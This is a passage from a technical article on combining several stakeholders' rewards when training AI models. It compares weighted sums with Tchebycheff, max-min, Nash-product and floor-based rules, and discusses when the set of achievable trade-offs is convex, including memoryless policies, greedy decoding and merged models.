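The philosopher John Broome tried to keep both Diamond's intuition and Harsanyi's theorem. He argued that unfair treatment harms the person treated unfairly, so losing a fair coin flip is a different outcome from being passed over without one. Once utilities include this harm, a weighted sum can prefer the coin flip. This is difficult to apply in training because a typical reward function receives only the prompt and the response. Such a function would give the beach plan the same reward whether the model chose it by a fair coin flip or always chooses it.

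Equal weights make the coin flip an optimum, so Diamond's objection does not show that suitable weights are missing. But to strictly prefer the coin flip to always returning A, society needs a score that is not linear in the average rewards. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal derived one such score, a quadratic, in 1992 from assumptions that allow a preference for fair lotteries.

People who care about each outcome disagree with Harsanyi for a different reason. They might choose D even though both friends expect more from the coin flip, so they reject the idea that society should follow what everyone prefers beforehand. Marc Fleurbaey defended such a view in 2010. Each friend accepts the coin flip only because they don't know who will lose, but it is already certain that someone will. This argument is strongest when the loss is serious and the choice happens once. If the friends will spend many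 afternoons together, their losses should roughly even out, and choosing D every time would leave both worse off than flipping the coin.

A developer who shares this concern can add a third reward function that scores each response by the smaller of the two friends' rewards. A then earns (1, 0, 0), B earns (0, 1, 0) and D earns (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, D scores 0.4, while A, B and every mixture of them score 0.3. The set of achievable vectors is still convex, now in three dimensions, but the objective is no longer a weighted sum of the stakeholders' own rewards.

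## How learned policies can lose convexity

The convexity results in the previous section assume that the model can give each response with any probability, which a trained model may not be able to do. Yining Lu, Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights miss parts of the front in language-model training, citing the non-convex relation between a network's parameters and its average rewards. That relation makes training harder, but it doesn't by itself make any trade-off unsupported.

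### Parameters and rewards

Suppose a model can return only A or B and has a single parameter θ. As θ rises, the probability p of returning A climbs from 0 to 0.6, dips to 0.4 and then climbs to 1. With weights 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.3 + 0.4p, so the optimum is p = 1. Gradient ascent from a low θ stops at the local maximum, p = 0.6, because a small step in either direction lowers the score. Training has failed, but p can take every value from 0 to 1, so the achievable set is still the whole segment from A to B, and every point on it is supported.

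The achievable set depends only on which policies the parameters can produce. A policy's reward vector is a linear function of its distribution over complete responses, so if the policy class contains every weighted average of any two of its distributions, the achievable set is convex, however complicated the network is. Some restrictions on the model preserve convexity, such as a cap on the KL divergence from a reference model, because the divergence of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the divergences.

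The confusion may come from a theorem about convexity in the parameters. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) state that if each loss is a convex function of the parameters, every Pareto-optimal point is a solution for some weights. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition, so the theorem doesn't establish whether weighted sums can reach all of their Pareto-optimal points.

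Jiang and colleagues describe a case where the conclusion still holds, which they call *hidden convexity*. Sequential decision problems with a KL penalty are generally non-convex in the policy's action probabilities, but they become strongly convex if we describe each policy by its state-action frequencies instead. The two descriptions match one to one as long as every policy visits every state often enough. Varying the weights therefore reaches the whole penalised front, as it did for a single prompt.

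### Making the same choice twice

The opposite can also happen: a model with one simple parameter can have a non-convex achievable set.

Suppose the friends have two free afternoons. The museum's tour comes in two halves, and the first friend gets a reward of 1 only if they see both. The second friend wants a two-part surfing lesson at the beach and also gets 1 only for both parts. The model picks the museum with the same probability p each afternoon, and its second choice can't depend on its first. The chance of two museum afternoons is p × p, so the reward vector is

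(p², (1 − p)²)

Each of these points is Pareto optimal among such policies, because raising p helps the first friend and hurts the second. But the curve bends towards the origin. At p = 0.5 it passes through (0.25, 0.25), well below the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

With weight w on the first friend, the score is wp² + (1 − w)(1 − p)². Its slope is

2(p − (1 − w))

The score is lowest at p = 1 − w, where the slope is zero, because the slope is negative below that point and positive above it. The highest score is always at p = 0 or p = 1, so no point between the ends is supported. In their survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) note that weighted sums find only the endpoints of a front that bends this way.

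Gradient ascent moves away from the stationary point towards one of the ends, and the starting point can matter more than the weights. With w = 0.6, the stationary point is at p = 0.4. A model that starts at p = 0.3 therefore moves to p = 0, where the score is 0.4, although p = 1 would score 0.6.

One bit of memory solves the problem. If the model remembers its first choice, it can pick the museum with probability p on the first afternoon and repeat that choice on the second:

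| p | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 0.25 | (0.06, 0.56) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.75 | (0.56, 0.06) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The model needs a memory of its earlier choice. Information about which afternoon it is doesn't help, because with probability p on the first afternoon and q on the second, the rewards are pq and (1 − p)(1 − q), and no such pair lies above the original curve.

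A language model conditions on its own earlier tokens, so if it plans both afternoons in one response, it can learn to repeat its first choice for the second afternoon. The problem returns if the friends ask about each afternoon in a separate conversation and nothing carries over. The developer could then restore (0.5, 0.5) by putting the result of a single coin flip into both prompts.

### Hidden states

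The two afternoons are a small example of *partial observability*, where an agent can't tell some states apart and has to act the same way in all of them. Müller and Montúfar (2021) showed in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that if such an agent also has no memory, its state-action frequencies must satisfy polynomial constraints as well as the linear equations from the previous section, so the achievable frequencies can form a curved piece of the polytope.

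For an agent that sees nothing and has two actions, the constraint for each pair of states s and t is

μ(s, a) × μ(t, b) = μ(s, b) × μ(t, a)

In the example, let s be the second afternoon after a museum visit, t the second afternoon after a beach visit, a the museum and b the beach. Without memory, the four frequencies are p², (1 − p)², p(1 − p) and p(1 − p), so both sides equal p²(1 − p)². A coin flip between two museum afternoons and two beach afternoons has frequencies 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which make the left side 0.25 and the right side 0, so no policy without memory can match them. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (Müller and Montúfar, 2022) shows that the extra constraints are quadratic equations like this one when each state always produces the same observation.

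Hidden states also affect the search for an optimum. Müller and Montúfar note that in fully observed problems, under mild conditions, every policy at which the gradient is zero is globally optimal. With hidden states, there can be local optima that are worse than the global one, like p = 0 in the example above. Their general remedy for the missing memory is the one used for the two friends, which is to treat a finite memory as part of the state.

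Whether a restricted policy class produces unsupported points also depends on the rewards. Suppose each friend is happy with at least *one* afternoon of their choice. The same memoryless policies then earn (1 − (1 − p)², 1 − p²), which is (0.75, 0.75) at p = 0.5. This curve bulges outwards, and the optimum for weight w is p = w, so every point on the curve is the only optimum for some weight. A model with memory could still do better by alternating, which would earn (1, 1), but weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off among memoryless policies.

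### Networks with too few features

A network can also be too small to perform well for every stakeholder at once. Hu and colleagues studied this in multi-task learning, where one network learns several prediction tasks. Each task corresponds to a stakeholder, and a lower loss corresponds to a higher reward.

Hu and colleagues studied linear networks with two layers. The first layer, which all tasks share, turns the input into q numbers, called features. Each task then has its own final layer, which multiplies the features by constants and adds the results to make a prediction. With k tasks and at least k features, every task can reach its lowest possible loss at the same time, so the Pareto front is a single point, and minimising a weighted sum of the losses reaches it for any positive weights. With fewer features, the tasks compete. They analysed the two extremes of this case, q = 1 and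 q = k − 1.

With one feature, we can score each task by the share of its predictable variation that the feature captures. This is the square of the correlation between the feature and the task's best linear prediction. Suppose there are three tasks, and the best predictions for any two of them have a correlation of −0.4. Some of the possible features are:

| Feature | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
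| Best prediction for task 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Difference between the best predictions for tasks 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A compromise | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The compromise is Pareto optimal because no other single feature improves one task without hurting another. But using the first feature 15% of the time and the second 85% would average about (0.15, 0.62, 0.62), which is better for all three tasks. The compromise therefore lies below the convex hull, and no choice of weights makes it optimal.

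Such points arise because a task's final layer can multiply the feature by a negative constant, so a correlation of −0.5 is as useful as one of 0.5. As the feature varies, its correlations with the k tasks trace out an ellipsoid. Squaring the correlations folds the ellipsoid into one surface for each pattern of plus and minus signs. There are 2^k patterns, but negating the feature flips every sign without changing any score, which leaves 2^(k−1) surfaces, or four for three tasks.

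The compromise lies on a crease where two of the surfaces meet, since correlations of (0.32, −0.74, 0.74) and (−0.32, −0.74, 0.74) give the same scores. A supporting plane would have to be tangent to both surfaces there, but they slope in different directions. Hu and colleagues call this *gradient disagreement*.

They prove that for q = 1, weighted sums reach the whole front if we can reverse the signs of some tasks' predictions so that no two tasks are negatively correlated (condition C1). The three tasks above fail C1, because reversing one of them makes it positively correlated with the other two but leaves those two negatively correlated with each other. For q = k − 1, the corresponding condition, C2, is that some choice of sign reversals leaves no negative entries in the inverse of the matrix of inner products between the best predictions. Both conditions are also necessary, under two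 technical assumptions about the front that aren't needed for three tasks.

C1 becomes very unlikely as the number of tasks grows, if the tasks are unrelated. Hu and colleagues show that if the best predictions are independent draws from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, C1 holds with probability 2^(−O(k²)), meaning that the exponent grows with the square of the number of tasks. We can see where the square comes from by treating the sign of each pair's correlation as an independent coin flip. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and only 2^(k−1) of the possible sign patterns satisfy C1, so the probability is

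2^(−(k−1)(k−2)/2)

This is 1/2 for three tasks, 1/64 for five and about one in 69 billion for ten. But real stakeholders' rewards are rarely this unrelated. For example, if everyone prefers correct answers to wrong ones, their rewards will tend to be positively correlated, which makes C1 easier to satisfy.

Hu and colleagues also tested the theory on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting a robot's torques from its positions, velocities and accelerations. They chose three of the seven torques, a combination that fails C1, and fitted 100,000 linear models with one feature, each time weighting the three torques' errors at random. The results clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where one or two torques were predicted well at the expense of the rest, and left a large region in the middle empty.

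Two versions of the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) did find points in that region. MGDA takes steps that reduce every loss at once and stops when no such step exists. This happens at *Pareto-stationary* points, where some weighted average of the tasks' gradients is zero. Unlike gradient ascent on a weighted sum, MGDA stays at such a point even when the weighted score there is a minimum. In the example with two afternoons, every p between 0 and 1 is Pareto stationary, so MGDA would stay where it started. It can therefore return a point that weighted sums miss, but the developer has little control over which one.

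Hu and colleagues propose picking one of two trained networks at random for each input, which makes the achievable set convex again. Their analysis covers only linear networks whose tasks share the same inputs, and excludes values of q between the two extremes. They say it is unclear whether the results extend to non-linear networks.

### Experiments with larger networks

Experiments on deep networks had seemed to show the opposite. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate from English into two languages at once, such as French and Chinese. They varied the share of training examples from each language, which has the same effect on the average loss as varying the weights. They trained 54 models for each front, one for each combination of nine shares and six learning rates. They compared these with models trained by specialised optimisers, including MGDA, that adjust the balance between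 tasks during training.

All the specialised optimisers ended up on the front that the weighted sums had already traced. In most runs, the weights these optimisers assigned to the tasks barely changed. Weighted sums also traced the front on CityScapes, where a network labels street scenes and estimates depth. On CelebA, which has 40 tasks about facial attributes, the choice of optimiser mattered much less than settings such as the learning rate. Xin and colleagues suspect that poorly tuned baselines explain many of the gains earlier papers reported for specialised optimisers.

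The comparison can't rule out trade-offs that both approaches missed. It is still evidence against a large dent in these fronts, because MGDA can converge to points in a dent that maximizing a weighted sum can't reach.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion using only equal weights. After they added standard regularisation, which limits overfitting, no specialised optimiser consistently beat equal weights on three image datasets. The same was true in reinforcement learning on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. With 50 tasks, a run with equal weights took about 15 hours, while three of the specialised optimisers needed more than a week. These experiments mostly measure average performance at a single choice of weights, so they provide little evidence about how much of the front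 weighted sums can reach.

Another of their results helps explain the disagreement. Without regularisation on CelebA, equal weights and most of the specialised optimisers quickly drove every task's training loss towards its minimum. The network was large enough that the tasks hardly conflicted in training, as in Hu and colleagues' case with at least as many features as tasks. The Pareto front of training losses is then close to a single point, so weighted sums can miss almost none of it.

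This can't be the whole explanation, because Xin and colleagues used a small translation model to make the languages compete, and still found no advantage for the specialised optimisers. Another likely reason is that, for squared error and for the log loss used in translation, averaging two models' predictions gives a loss no higher than the average of their losses. So if a network can roughly reproduce the average of any two networks of its kind, the front has no deep non-convex regions. Hu and colleagues' networks can't do this, because the average of two networks with one feature each generally needs two features. A large non-linear network has much more capacity to represent such averages.

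Hu and colleagues argue that the theorem about convex losses can't explain the experiments, because the networks are non-convex. They don't dispute the experiments themselves, but they argue that researchers need a new theory of why weighted sums work so well in practice.

Later results are mixed. *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (2023) improved on the front that fixed weights produced when one language had far more data than the other. A model that another training method beats on every task was never Pareto optimal, so this result suggests a problem with training rather than unsupported points. *AutoScale* (2025) acknowledges that weighted sums miss non-convex parts of a front in theory, but describes finding good weights efficiently as the main open problem in practice.

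In reinforcement learning, *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a non-linear rule was more robust than the alternatives when the front was highly non-convex. The front can't be non-convex in a standard sequential problem if the rewards are averages and the network can represent every randomized policy, so at least one of these conditions must fail in that case.

### Greedy decoding

Language models can also lose convexity after training if developers run them with *greedy decoding*, where the model always outputs the most likely next token and so gives the same response to a prompt every time. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) and *Divide and Conquer* (2024) both state the convexity result specifically for stochastic policies, but greedy decoding makes the policy deterministic.

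In the earlier example with A, B and a KL penalty, the trained model returned A 73% of the time at a first weight of 0.55. With greedy decoding, it always returns A at that weight and always returns B at a first weight of 0.45. Users therefore see only the two extremes, even though the developer trained a range of compromises.

Lowering the *temperature* makes likely tokens even more likely, but this is less drastic. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of A rises from 73% to 88%. This changes the trade-off users get, but the developer can still train the model to produce any mix of A and B. The achievable set becomes non-convex only when no randomness is left.

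Greedy decoding disrupts convexity most when a few prompts make up much of the traffic, because the set of achievable average rewards is nearly convex when fixed responses are spread over many different prompts, as the previous section showed. A developer who evaluates a greedy model on a handful of prompts could therefore see a dent in the Pareto front that would almost vanish in normal use.

### Saved and merged models

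Developers sometimes train several models and then choose one to release. The policy class then contains only the saved models, however flexible each network was during training. Suppose three saved models earn (0.9, 0.3), (0.55, 0.55) and (0.3, 0.9). The halfway point between the first and the third is (0.6, 0.6), which is better for both stakeholders than the second model, so a weighted sum never selects the second, even though it is the only one that gives both stakeholders the same reward. This matters if every user has to get the same model. If the developer can send each request to the first or the third model with equal probability, the second is no longer Pareto optimal.

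Another option is to *merge* two trained models by averaging their parameters. This produces a continuous range of models, but averaging parameters is not the same as averaging rewards. In the example with two afternoons, averaging the parameter p of a model that always picks the museum (p = 1) and one that always picks the beach (p = 0) gives p = 0.5. A coin flip between the two original models earns (0.5, 0.5) whether each friend needs both afternoons or only one. The merged model earns (0.25, 0.25) if each friend needs both and (0.75, 0.75) if each needs only one.

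Merging two models can produce a set of achievable rewards that curves inward or outward between them. If it curves inward, maximizing a weighted sum selects only the two originals. If it curves outward, it can select any of the merged models. A developer can check a merged model by comparing it with choosing randomly between the originals. If doing so with some probability gives every stakeholder a higher expected reward, no weights will select the merged model.

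## Selection rules that reach what weighted sums miss

If the model always gives the same response to the afternoon prompt, no weighted sum of the two friends' rewards selects the hurried visit D, but other ways of combining the rewards do.

### The largest shortfall

The best-known alternative is the weighted Tchebycheff rule. It starts from the *ideal point*, which lists the highest average reward each stakeholder could get if the model served only them. For the afternoon prompt this is (1, 1), which no response achieves. The rule multiplies each stakeholder's shortfall from the ideal point by a weight, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In symbols, it minimises

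max over i of λᵢ(zᵢ\* − rᵢ)

where rᵢ is stakeholder i's average reward, zᵢ\* is their entry in the ideal point and λᵢ is their weight. With equal weights of 0.5, the scores are:

| Policy | Average rewards | Weighted shortfalls | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | (0, 1) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Always D | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Coin flip between A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 |

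D wins among the fixed responses. If the model can randomise, the coin flip wins instead, which is correct because D is then no longer Pareto optimal.

Policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, which can't touch the bottom of a dent. Tchebycheff scoring can reach that point because policies with equal scores lie on an L-shaped line whose corner points towards the origin. The better policies lie in the quarter-plane bounded by the L, and the corner of that region fits into the dent.

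*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* states that, in sequential decisions, a policy is weakly Pareto-optimal exactly when it minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point for some strictly positive weights. This holds whatever the shape of the achievable set. To select a particular weakly Pareto-optimal trade-off z, we make each stakeholder's weight inversely proportional to their shortfall at z. All the weighted shortfalls at z are then equal, so a policy with a smaller maximum would have to be better than z for everyone, which is impossible. A stakeholder with no shortfall would need an infinite weight, so the paper adds a small positive number to every entry of the ideal point.

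In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, the ideal point combines the largest treasure, 124, with the shortest trip, 1 step. The treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps, so it falls short by 74 in treasure and 13 in time. With weights of about 0.15 on treasure and 0.85 on time, both weighted shortfalls are 11.1. For the next-best treasure, worth 74, the larger weighted shortfall is 13.6. The rule therefore selects the treasure worth 50, which no weighted sum can reach.

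The weights let the developer choose between trade-offs. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* contrasts the rule with another measure, the Pareto suboptimality gap, which is roughly the amount we would have to add to each of a policy's rewards before no Pareto-optimal policy was better for everyone. The gap is zero for exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal policies, so minimising it can reach all of them. But A, B and D all have a gap of zero, so minimising it gives the developer no way to choose D over A or B.

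### Ties and the smooth version

The Tchebycheff rule scores a response only by its largest weighted shortfall, so an improvement for anyone else can leave the score unchanged. Suppose the model learns a response F that adds a longer swim to D and earns (0.4, 0.5). With equal weights, D and F both score 0.3 because the first friend's shortfall determines the score and is the same in both. An optimiser may return D even though F is better for the second friend and no worse for the first.

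Some weights avoid this problem. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* proves that for every Pareto-optimal trade-off, there are weights for which all optima have the same reward vector. But the developer can't tell from the weights alone whether they have this property, whereas strictly positive weights in a weighted sum guarantee a Pareto-optimal result.

A common remedy is to add a small tie-breaking term. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes this for robots that minimise several costs. The planner adds ρ times the sum of the costs, where ρ is a small positive number. For rewards, we subtract ρ times their sum. With ρ = 0.01, D scores 0.292 and F scores 0.291, so F's lower score wins. If ρ were above 2, the sum would outweigh the rest of the score, and A and B would win again.

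The smooth Tchebycheff rule avoids the tie by replacing the maximum with a function that depends on every shortfall. It minimises

μ log(sum over i of exp(λᵢ(zᵢ\* − rᵢ)/μ))

where μ is a positive number. The exponential makes the largest weighted shortfall count most, but raising any stakeholder's reward still lowers the score. Every optimum for strictly positive weights is therefore Pareto optimal. With μ = 0.1, D scores 0.369 and F scores 0.347.

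With n stakeholders, the smooth score exceeds the largest weighted shortfall by at most μ log n, so a small μ gives almost the original rule. A large μ gives almost a weighted sum, because the exponentials are then nearly linear. Among A, B and D with equal weights, D wins if μ is below about 0.61, and A and B win if it is higher. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* proves that for deterministic policies, the smooth rule reaches the whole Pareto front once μ is small enough. For random policies in a standard sequential problem, it reaches the whole front with any positive μ.

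### Max-min and the Nash product

The max-min rule picks the policy whose smallest average reward is largest. It is the same as the equal-weight Tchebycheff rule when all entries of the ideal point are equal, so it also selects D among the fixed responses and the coin flip among random ones.

Theorem 4.4 in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes what max-min can and can't do when the achievable set is compact:

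1. Every max-min optimum is weakly Pareto optimal.
2. At least one max-min optimum is Pareto optimal.
3. Some max-min optima may not be Pareto optimal.
4. Some Pareto-optimal policies may not be max-min optima.

To prove part 2, we choose a policy with the largest sum of rewards among the max-min optima. Any policy that improved on it for one stakeholder without hurting any other would also be a max-min optimum and have a larger sum, so no such policy exists.

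The two friends at the fork in the road illustrate parts 3 and 4. The first friend can never expect more than 1, and the plan "north, then south" gives the friends (1, 2), so the best possible minimum is 1. The plan "north, north, then south" has the same minimum but gives them (1, 1), because it makes the second friend wait longer without benefiting the first. The plan "south, then north" gives them (1/2, 4) and is Pareto optimal, but max-min without weights never selects it, even if a developer prefers it.

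Max-min chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights, because the smallest of several rewards is also their smallest possible weighted average. If the stakeholders agree about how the world works, linear programming can find this policy by maximising a number t subject to every stakeholder's average reward being at least t. If they disagree, Grand-Clément notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, as is maximising a weighted sum.

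Max-min only makes sense if a reward of 0.5 means the same thing for everyone. Suppose we multiply the first friend's reward by ten. A model that returns A with probability p then gives the two friends expected rewards of 10p and 1 − p. Max-min now selects p = 1/11, so the second friend gets the beach ten times out of eleven merely because we changed the units.

The *Nash product* doesn't have this problem. John Nash proposed it in 1950 to solve bargaining problems. It multiplies the stakeholders' gains over what they would get without an agreement. With a baseline of zero, the change of units multiplies every policy's product by ten, so the coin flip still scores highest, or D if the model can't randomise.

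A developer can favour one stakeholder by raising the rewards to different powers, but even then the Nash product doesn't reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off. Among the saved models from the previous section, with rewards of (0.9, 0.3), (0.55, 0.55) and (0.3, 0.9), it selects the unsupported middle one, whose product is 0.30 while the others' is 0.27. If the middle model earned only (0.5, 0.5), its product would be 0.25 and the rule would select one of the others. Changing the powers wouldn't help, because maximising the product is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the *logarithms* of the rewards, and on a logarithmic scale the middle model still lies below the line between the other two. The Tchebycheff rule, which picks the lowest score, can select it. With equal weights and an ideal point of (0.9, 0.9), the middle model scores 0.2 and the others score 0.3.

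### Floors on the other rewards

A developer can also maximise one stakeholder's reward while requiring at least a given amount for each of the others. This is often the most natural way to state the developer's goal. For example, the developer might want the best result for the first friend that still gives the second friend at least 0.4. Among the fixed responses, B and D meet this minimum, and D is better for the first friend.

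Floors can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off, whatever the shape of the achievable set. To select z, we set each floor to the reward z gives that stakeholder. If a policy met these floors and gave the remaining stakeholder more, z would not be Pareto optimal. As with max-min, several policies may tie for the best result, and some may be worse than others for the stakeholders with floors.

The difficulty is that standard training methods need a single reward. The usual solution is to give each floor a *multiplier*, a price for falling short of it. With a floor of 0.4 and a multiplier k, training maximises

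r₁ + k(r₂ − 0.4)

For a fixed k, this is a weighted sum with weights 1 and k, minus a constant. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about C-MORL, a method that trains some policies with fixed weights and then fills in the rest of the front by maximising one reward subject to floors on the others. C-MORL enforces the floors with multipliers, so it still optimises a weighted sum, but it adjusts the weights during training.

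The scores of the three responses show what goes wrong:

| Multiplier k | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

D never wins. The usual procedure raises k while the policy is below the floor and lowers it while the policy is above. Here, the model returns A until k passes 1, then B until k falls below 1, and keeps alternating. If the developer stops the run and keeps the current model, that model either falls below the floor or gives the first friend nothing.

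For any k, a policy that meets the floor scores at least its r₁, so the highest score in the table is an upper bound on what the first friend can get. The lowest bound is 0.6, at k = 1, but the best fixed response that meets the floor gives the first friend 0.4. The difference of 0.2 is the *duality gap*. It arises because the lowest bound is the most the first friend can get on the convex hull while meeting the floor, and the hull includes random mixtures of responses. For example, returning A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns (0.6, 0.4).

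If the model can randomise, this mixture is achievable and the gap disappears. More generally, there is no gap when the achievable set is convex and some policy exceeds every floor. Even then, all mixtures of A and B score the same at k = 1, so knowing the multiplier doesn't tell the developer which one to use. The developer can find the right mixture by averaging over the policies from the run, because k stays near 1 only if the model returns B about 40% of the time.

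For fixed responses, penalising only shortfalls below the floor removes the gap. The multiplier also gives B credit for exceeding the floor, which the developer didn't ask for. Training can instead maximise r₁ − k × max(0, 0.4 − r₂), which is not a weighted sum of the rewards and gives no credit for exceeding the floor. A then scores 1 − 0.4k, B scores 0 and D scores 0.4, so D scores highest whenever k is above 1.5.

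### What these rules do on a convex set

When the achievable set is convex, weighted sums already reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off, so a non-linear rule can't find new ones. It can still be useful for settling ties.

Let W be a smooth score that increases with each stakeholder's average reward, and let z be the point that maximises W over a convex achievable set. Take any other achievable point y. The whole line segment from z to y is achievable, so W can't rise as we start to move from z towards y. Its rate of change in that direction is ∇W(z)·(y − z), where the gradient ∇W(z) lists how fast W increases with each reward. This rate can't be positive, so

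∇W(z)·y ≤ ∇W(z)·z

z also maximises the weighted sum whose weights are the entries of ∇W(z). Conversely, if W is concave, any point z that maximises the weighted sum with weights ∇W(z) also maximises W.

For example, the logarithm of the Nash product has the gradient (1/r₁, 1/r₂), which is (2, 2) at the coin flip, so the weights are equal. The argument fails on a non-convex set because the line segment may not be achievable. Among the fixed responses, D maximises the Nash product. The gradient at D also gives equal weights, but A and B have higher equally weighted sums than D.

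On the triangle with corners A, B and E, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give (0.85, 0.35) the same score as the rest of its edge. The concave score W = 0.85 log r₁ + 0.15 log r₂ breaks this tie in favour of (0.85, 0.35). Its gradient there is (1, 0.43), which is in the same 7 to 3 ratio as the weights, so the point maximises W over the triangle. It is the only maximum because W is strictly concave.

The Tchebycheff rule can do the same. With weights of about 0.81 and 0.19, it selects only (0.85, 0.35). Small errors in the weights move its optimum only slightly. Raising the first weight from 0.8 to 0.83 moves it from (0.84, 0.37) to (0.86, 0.32), whereas the weighted sum's optimum jumps from one end of the edge to the other. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends the Tchebycheff rule partly for this reason, even when the model can randomise.

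The developer can also use the gradient to train the model. If the model currently returns A nine times in ten, the gradient of log r₁ + log r₂ weights r₁ by 0.1 and r₂ by 0.9, which pushes the model towards B. As the model returns B more often, the weights even out, and they are equal when it reaches the coin flip. Fixed equal weights would have left the model where it started. However, the developer needs good estimates of the average rewards, because the weights depend on them.

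The Tchebycheff score has no gradient where two weighted shortfalls tie for largest, and its optimum is often at such a point. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* gets around this by using a second set of weights. The largest of several numbers is also their largest possible weighted average, so minimising the largest weighted shortfall means finding the policy that minimises this average when the second weights are chosen to maximise it. The paper's algorithm, TchRL, alternates between increasing the second weights on the stakeholders with the largest weighted shortfalls and finding the best policy for the resulting weighted sum.

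On the afternoon prompt with equal Tchebycheff weights, TchRL would therefore alternate between A and B. Its output is a mixture that picks one of the policies from the run at random, which is close to the coin flip. It would never return D, because each step optimises a weighted sum. The last policy from the run would be a poor substitute for the mixture, since it would return A every time or B every time. The guarantee covers only random policies, and the paper leaves efficient algorithms for deterministic ones as an open question.

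TchRL needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, to get within ε of the best Tchebycheff score, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. A second version explores the environment once without weights, and can then compute a policy for any weights from the same data. This saves a lot of exploration if the developer wants many points on the front.

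### The costs of leaving the weighted sum

Unlike a weighted sum, the largest weighted shortfall doesn't add up over time steps. Suppose the friends have two afternoons, and the model gives a fixed response for each. The ideal total is (2, 2). If the developer applies the Tchebycheff rule with equal weights to each afternoon separately, it selects D both times. The total is then (0.8, 0.8), and the largest weighted shortfall is 0.6. Choosing A on the first afternoon and B on the second gives a total of (1, 1) and reduces the largest weighted shortfall to 0.5. The model has to consider both afternoons together to find this plan.

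Minimising the largest weighted cost instead of the weighted sum makes some problems much harder. Kalavadia and colleagues study robots that have to keep their routes short while staying away from obstacles. With a weighted sum, each piece of a route has a single cost, so a planner only needs to store the lowest-cost route to each place. A planner that minimises the largest weighted cost may have to store every Pareto-optimal route to each place, and the number of these routes can grow exponentially. Finding the best route is then NP-hard, although the weighted-sum version can be solved in polynomial time.

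Their solution uses weighted sums for small parts of the problem. It repeatedly removes a random stretch of the current route, reconnects the ends by minimising a weighted sum with new weights, and keeps track of the route with the smallest weighted maximum. This can help because a stretch can be supported among the ways of connecting its ends even if the whole route is unsupported. In simulations, the method found routes about as good as those of existing planners for the weighted maximum, 10 to 100 times faster.

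Kalavadia and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a developer loses by using a weighted sum instead. Let n be the number of costs, all non-negative, and use the same weights for both rules. The route with the smallest weighted sum then has a largest weighted cost at most n times the best possible. The proof has three steps:

1. The largest weighted cost of any route is at most its weighted sum.
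2. The route with the smallest weighted sum has, by definition, a weighted sum no higher than that of the route with the smallest maximum.
3. The latter's weighted sum has n terms, none larger than its maximum, so it is at most n times that maximum.

If we minimize the weighted sum of the friends' shortfalls, we get A or B, whose largest weighted shortfall is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for D. The ratio is 1.67, within the bound of 2. If D earned (0.49, 0.49), the ratio would be 1.96, so the bound is nearly tight. Different weights wouldn't help, since the weighted sum would still return A or B. In general, finding the weights whose optimum has the smallest maximum is NP-hard.

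The bound concerns shortfalls, so even a moderate factor can correspond to a large difference in reward. Here the factor is 1.67, while the second friend gets nothing from A and 0.4 from D.

The Tchebycheff rule also needs an ideal point, which the developer usually doesn't know. TchRL estimates it by learning an extra policy for each stakeholder. *GraphAllocBench*, a benchmark in which an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands, uses the highest reward seen so far. This takes less compute, but the estimate changes whenever the agent finds a higher reward, which can make training unstable.

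A poor estimate of the ideal point can also change which plan the rule selects. Suppose training hasn't yet found a good museum plan, so the estimated ideal point is (0.5, 1) instead of (1, 1). With equal weights, B's largest weighted shortfall is 0.25 and D's is still 0.3, so the rule now selects B. The first friend gets nothing because the developer underestimated what the model could do for them.

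A developer who uses the Tchebycheff score as the reward for each response gets D even if the model can randomise, because the coin flip scores 0.25 only when the developer applies the rule to average rewards.

### Results from training

The theoretical guarantees require training to find the optimum, which is a strong assumption for neural networks. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore aim only for Pareto-stationary policies, where no small change to the parameters improves every reward at once. Every Pareto-optimal policy has this property, but many worse policies have it too.

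Their algorithm, MOCHA, combines the Tchebycheff rule with MGDA. In the example with two afternoons and no memory, MGDA alone stays wherever it starts. But with equal Tchebycheff weights, the largest shortfall is smallest when the model picks the museum with probability 0.5, and small steps that reduce this shortfall lead there from any starting point.

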